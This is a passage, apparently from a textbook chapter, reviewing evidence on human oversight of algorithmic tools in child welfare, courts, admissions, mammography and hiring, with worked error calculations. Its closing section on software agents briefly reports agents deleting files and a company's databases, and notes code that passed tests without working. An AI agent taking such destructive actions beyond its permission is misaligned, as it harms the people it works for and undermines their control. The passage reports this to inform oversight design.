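Field studies follow people doing their normal work, with their usual colleagues, deadlines and information. But researchers seldom know which decision was right, so they have to judge oversight by something else, such as a corrected score, a later hospital admission or a new arrest. Some of the disagreement about whether oversight works comes from these different measures.

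### Child welfare workers

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that turned a family's records into a score from 1 to 20. If the score for a child's risk of ending up in foster care was 18 or higher, the screen labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in". A worker who did not want to investigate such a case needed a supervisor's approval.

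Some of the scores were wrong, mainly because faulty database queries had filled in zeros for families that did have a history. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. The decisions matched the correct scores, which the workers had never seen, better than the scores they were shown. Among cases shown with a score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score and around 30% of the others. More than half of the investigated cases with underestimated scores led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases, so workers were probably right to override many of the scores that were too low.

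The workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases with the mandatory label and 57% of those that had the label by mistake. Some of those families may have needed a visit anyway, since the score leaves out what the caller said. But if workers had reliably recognised mistaken labels, the drop would have been much larger than nine points.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could still see the correct history in the original records and had learned the job before the tool existed. People hired later may not have that experience of working without the tool.

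The workers also kept the tool from widening a racial gap in investigations. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reran an earlier study with better data from the county. If the county had followed the scores alone, it would have investigated 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Workers using the tool investigated 50.2% and 43.1%, a gap of 7.1 points. The gap had been 7.8 points before the tool was introduced, so the workers hardly reduced the existing disparity.

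The same reanalysis reversed a finding about accuracy. In the first study, following the scores alone was 4.5 points more accurate than the workers' decisions. With the corrected data, it was 2 points less accurate, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which was better.

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a randomised trial in another American county, where teams of about five social workers discussed reports on 4,681 children. For a random set of families, the teams could also look up a risk score. Children in those families later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the score did not change the share of families the teams investigated.

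The teams did not achieve this by investigating more of the children with high scores. Their notes suggest that seeing the score drew their attention to things it did not cover, such as who had custody and what had changed since the last report. The benefit was concentrated in complicated cases, including those where the teams expressed uncertainty in their notes. The county had deliberately based the score only on the family's history, so it never included the new allegation, which the workers always had.

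This is good evidence that a tool can help experts, but weaker evidence that experts improve on a tool, because the law did not allow a group in which software decided alone. Grimon and Mills had to estimate how that group would have fared. Under assumptions that favoured the software, children did slightly better with the teams, but the difference could have been due to chance. The abstract's statement that people and algorithm together "would outperform" automation is therefore too strong, at least about the children's safety.

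### Judges

Judges have plenty of authority to depart from a score, and their results are worse. In the early 2000s, Virginia began giving judges risk scores for people convicted of nonviolent felonies, with a recommendation to keep low-risk defendants out of prison and jail. Stevenson and Doleac (2019) found in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* that judges followed fewer than half of these recommendations. Defendants who just qualified for the recommendation were still six percentage points less likely to be locked up than those who just missed it. But reoffending did not clearly fall, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

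One reason is that judges were lenient with young defendants, who tend to have high risk scores because age is one of the best predictors of crime. If judges had followed every recommendation, the probability of incarceration for young defendants would have risen by 15 points relative to older ones. It rose by four. A judge who overrides the score because they consider a 19-year-old less culpable has not made a mistake, since the score measures only risk. In the version published in 2024, Stevenson and Doleac estimate that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for the young, so two worthwhile goals were in conflict.

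Other departures from the scores are harder to defend. In the courts where the scores had the most influence, judges were more often lenient with white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same high score.

Bail decisions are easier to assess because they have a narrower aim, largely to prevent misconduct before trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

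In a review of the field in *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) describe what set the better judges apart. They were less likely to release people with violent charges or aggravating circumstances. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of how someone will behave before trial. Both groups had information that the algorithm lacked, but only the better judges used it well. That group was only about six of the 62 judges in the sample.

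Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also discuss the first randomised field trial of such scores, which covered 1,891 cases. Grimon and Mills point out that a single judge decided them all, seeing the algorithm's recommendation only in a random set of cases. The judge followed the recommendations 70% of the time, and error rates did not differ significantly between cases with and without them. Other judges might have responded differently. The review finds little sign that judges rely on scores too much. This somewhat eases the worry about automation bias, but frequent overrides do not prove that oversight works well if most of them are no better than random.

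### Scores in admissions, AI in breast screening

Two recent field experiments are easy to read as evidence that experts catch a model's errors, though neither measured this.

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes how a selective American university scored 19,545 applications with two models that were about equally accurate. The models gave 73% of applicants different scores on a scale from 1 to 10. Admissions officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random. Among applicants whose two scores differed, the university admitted about 4.4% when officers saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one.

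The difference of 0.42 percentage points has a standard error of 0.33, so it could easily be due to chance. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to +1.1 points, and when only 4% of applicants get in, an extra 1.1 points would raise their chances by about a quarter. The experiment therefore cannot rule out an effect that applicants would care about. The difference would also have been zero if officers had ignored the scores entirely. The result suggests that arbitrary differences between models had little influence in this office, but it is not evidence that officers can tell a good score from a bad one.

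The breast screening trial was larger, with about 106,000 women in Sweden, and its result was more impressive (Gommers et al., 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). Radiologists with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and did so without raising more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common, but this difference was not statistically significant. In interim results, AI support reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

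The combined result of the AI and the radiologists is what matters to patients, but it does not show how often the radiologists caught the AI's errors. Suppose two hospitals each screen a group of women with 100 cancers among them. At the first, the AI flags 80 and the radiologists accept every flag but find none of the other 20. At the second, the AI flags 60 and the radiologists find 20 of the 40 it missed. Both hospitals detect 80 cancers. If an update then made the AI miss ten more, the first hospital would detect 70 and the second about 75, because the second hospital's radiologists would find about half of the additional ten.

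*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes error detection, in which people identify bad outputs and decide whether to override them, from synergy, in which people and AI together do better than either alone. The Swedish result is impressive, but it does not even establish synergy, because the comparison had no AI-only group. To measure error detection, researchers would need the AI's output, the radiologist's decision and the final diagnosis for each scan.

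### Reviewing 7,360 rejections

The employer in the hiring example could ask recruiters to reread every application the tool rejects. At five minutes each, the 7,360 rejections would take about 613 hours a year. The random interviews described earlier suggested that about 736 of these rejections are wrong. Assume that the reviewers restore 20% of the wrongly rejected applicants and also reverse 5% of the 6,624 sound rejections.

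| | Reviewers reverse it | Reviewers uphold it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong rejections | 147 | 589 | 736 |
| Sound rejections | 331 | 6,293 | 6,624 |
| All rejections | 478 | 6,882 | 7,360 |

The 20% is the review's sensitivity, the share of errors that it catches. The review reverses the rejections of 147 suitable applicants and misses 589 others. It also mistakenly reverses 331 sound rejections, so the total number of wrong decisions rises from 736 to 920. A 5% rate of mistaken reversals produces this many new errors because there are nine times as many sound rejections as wrong ones. The review would reduce the total number of errors only if its sensitivity were more than nine times its rate of mistaken reversals, and here it is only four times that rate.

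Reviewers can trade one kind of error for the other by changing how sure they must be before they intervene. If they acted only when almost certain, they might restore 10% of the suitable applicants and reverse 1% of the sound rejections, which would restore 74 people and add 66 errors. If they acted on the slightest doubt, the rates might be 40% and 15%, which would restore 294 people and add 994 errors. To restore more people without adding errors, they need better information or more time.

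As with a model's threshold, the right level of certainty depends on how bad each mistake is. Let p be the probability that an applicant is suitable, L the harm of losing a suitable applicant and C the cost of advancing an unsuitable one. A reviewer should reverse the rejection if p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means if

p > C/(C + L).

If losing a suitable applicant is four times as bad as wasting an interview, the threshold is 1/5, or 20%. On the same assumption, the review in the table is worth doing despite its extra errors, because it saves 147 suitable applicants, equivalent to 588 wasted interviews, and causes only 331 wasted interviews. Before counting the 613 hours it takes, the review breaks even when losing a suitable applicant is 2.25 times as bad as wasting an interview.

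The review does much less to reduce the age gap. If recruiters reversed the same share of rejections in both age groups, about 6.5%, the selection rates would rise to roughly 34.5% for younger applicants and 26.1% for older ones. The impact ratio would increase from 0.70 to 0.76, still below four-fifths. A recruiter who reads one application at a time cannot see the gap. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, which corrects individual outputs, from systemic oversight, in which someone looks at results across many cases and can have the model changed. This employer needs systemic oversight more than real-time oversight.

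### Four conditions

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarises four conditions that Sterz and colleagues argue are necessary for a person to oversee a system effectively. One is causal power, which means that the person can change or stop what the system does. Rite Aid's employees lacked it, since they could mark a face match as wrong but the photo stayed in the database. Another is epistemic access, which means knowing enough to recognise a problem and deal with it. The Dutch caseworkers who checked benefit applications lacked this because they saw neither the risk score nor the reason for a selection.

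Self-control means being in charge of one's own conduct, and not exhausted, for example. A recruiter who spent five minutes on each rejected application would read 96 in an eight-hour day, and would probably give the last few less attention than the first. Fitting intentions means wanting to do the job properly. An employer can undermine this by paying reviewers for speed, or by making it clear that nobody wants the tool's decisions reopened.

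How an organisation designs the work can affect several of these conditions at once. Faas and colleagues asked computer scientists and psychologists to check an AI's marking of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical mistakes or make sure borderline cases were marked fairly.

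The four conditions are more useful for explaining why oversight failed than for predicting that it will work. The bail judges had power, information and presumably good intentions, yet most of their overrides were no better than random. They arguably lacked epistemic access because they misjudged which facts mattered, but this became apparent only when researchers compared their decisions with outcomes. An employer that meets all four conditions on paper therefore still needs to test its reviewers.

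### Does oversight excuse bad tools?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveys 41 policies and argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. Most research, he notes, suggests that people cannot reliably correct algorithms. He argues that the requirement nevertheless reassures the public, so governments adopt tools they would otherwise have to improve or reject. When something goes wrong, the person who operated the tool is blamed instead of the officials and vendors who chose it.

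The Loomis case illustrates the second step. The Wisconsin Supreme Court had doubts about COMPAS but allowed judges to consider its scores as long as the scores did not determine the sentence. Green objects that there is no reason to show judges a score that is not allowed to change any sentence, and that allowing it to change sentences leaves the court's doubts about its quality unresolved.

For the third step, Green describes how police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial recognition match. The companies that supplied the system blamed the police investigation, as did the police chief, who said facial recognition had not failed. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the people who bought and sold such a system bear more responsibility than the detective who trusted it.

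The child welfare studies are the best evidence against the first step of Green's argument. Green mentions the Allegheny result but gives more weight to studies with contrary findings. The later randomised trial is also favourable to oversight, though it tested whether a tool improves people's decisions, which isn't quite the same as whether people correct a tool. The Virginia study gives another reason to doubt the first step, since some overrides that look like errors reflect aims that weren't built into the algorithm. But the finding that 90% of bail judges did worse than the algorithm supports Green's argument.

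A law can require oversight without shifting liability to the overseer. Colorado's 2026 Act, for example, divides fault for unlawful discrimination between vendor and deployer. But an organisation will often find it easier to discipline a recruiter than to cancel a contract and admit that buying the tool was a mistake.

Green would keep humans involved in decisions, but would require government agencies to first justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for a decision and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could use the algorithm only if it was approved. This proposal is more convincing than a general claim that people can't oversee algorithms, because it allows for cases where they can. A trial like the one in child protection would provide much of the evidence Green asks for.

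Better oversight would not answer every objection, though. Critics say that police use of facial recognition is unjust even when the technology is accurate. If a tool is unjust in this way, a competent reviewer cannot correct the injustice and only makes it harder to argue that nobody should use the tool.

### Testing and improving the reviewers

One remedy is to have people judge a case before they see the advice. Green cites experiments in which this improved decisions. It should reduce anchoring, and it leaves a record of how often the advice changed someone's mind and in which direction. But it takes a lot of time, because recruiters would have to assess the applications themselves, which the employer bought the tool to sort. The employer could instead do this for a random sample of applications to find out where the tool and the recruiters disagree.

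Planting errors is an inexpensive way to measure reviewers' sensitivity, the share of errors they catch. The employer could add 50 applications that experts consider clearly suitable to the pile of rejections. If the reviewers restore ten, their sensitivity is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 31%. The employer would also need to plant clearly unsuitable applications, because reviewers could otherwise score perfectly by reversing every rejection. The Allegheny glitch was an accidental test of this kind, and it showed that workers were better at recognising scores that were too low than scores that were too high. The employer could also tell only half the reviewers about the planted cases, to test whether knowing about them makes reviewers more alert.

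The evidence that lower caseloads help is mostly indirect. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which time pressure and complex tasks made people rely more on automated advice, but extra time may not help a recruiter who has no extra information. Still, the employer could spend the same 613 hours reviewing the 1,840 rejected applications closest to the threshold, at 20 minutes each. Suppose these include half of the 736 wrong rejections, and reviewers now reverse 50% of the wrong rejections they see and 3% of the correct ones. They would reinstate 184 wrongly rejected applicants and add only 44 errors.

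These rates are assumptions, and the plan can miss some errors. A tool that misreads an unusual résumé may score it far below the threshold, so nobody would look at it again. The employer should set aside some of the hours to review a random sample of the remaining rejections.

People who can override an algorithm need protection when they do so because they worry about blame. The economist Alex Albright studied bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in only some cases. Recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in marginal cases. This is consistent with judges feeling safer when they can point to a recommendation if a released defendant causes harm. By the same logic, a recruiter takes a personal risk by overriding the tool but not by following it. The employer could reduce that risk by promising not to punish honest overrides that turn out badly.

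Having the authority to override an algorithm doesn't make people good at it, as the bail judges show. An employer could start by testing all its recruiters with planted cases, giving them feedback, and assigning the difficult reviews to those who do best. It would need to test each recruiter on enough cases, because someone who gets six out of ten right may just have been lucky.

### Supervising software agents

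A software agent uses other programs to carry out a task in many steps, so its supervisor has to watch its actions as well as its results. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who use agents to write and change software. The developers set limits before an agent starts, plan the task with it, watch it work and review the result, whereas a recruiter who checks rejections only reviews the result.

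The earlier stages matter more with agents because some of their actions cannot be undone. Dhanorkar and colleagues mention agents that deleted files and, in one case, a company's databases. A person who discovers such a deletion in a review can no longer prevent it, so the supervisor has to exercise causal power beforehand, for example by denying the agent permission to delete anything.

Reviewing the agents' code is also difficult, because they produce more than people can comfortably read. Some developers therefore treat passing automated tests as a guarantee of correct code, although earlier research has found code that passed its tests but did not work. The developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Twelve of them worked for the same large technology company as the researchers. They were all experienced, so less expert supervisors may well struggle more.

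Suppose the employer replaces its screening tool with five agents that search for candidates, read applications and send rejections. If each agent takes one step a minute, a supervisor checking every step would have 12 seconds for each. A more realistic arrangement would let the agents read and sort freely but hold all rejections until the end of the week. The supervisor could then compare selection rates by age and review a sample before any rejections are sent.
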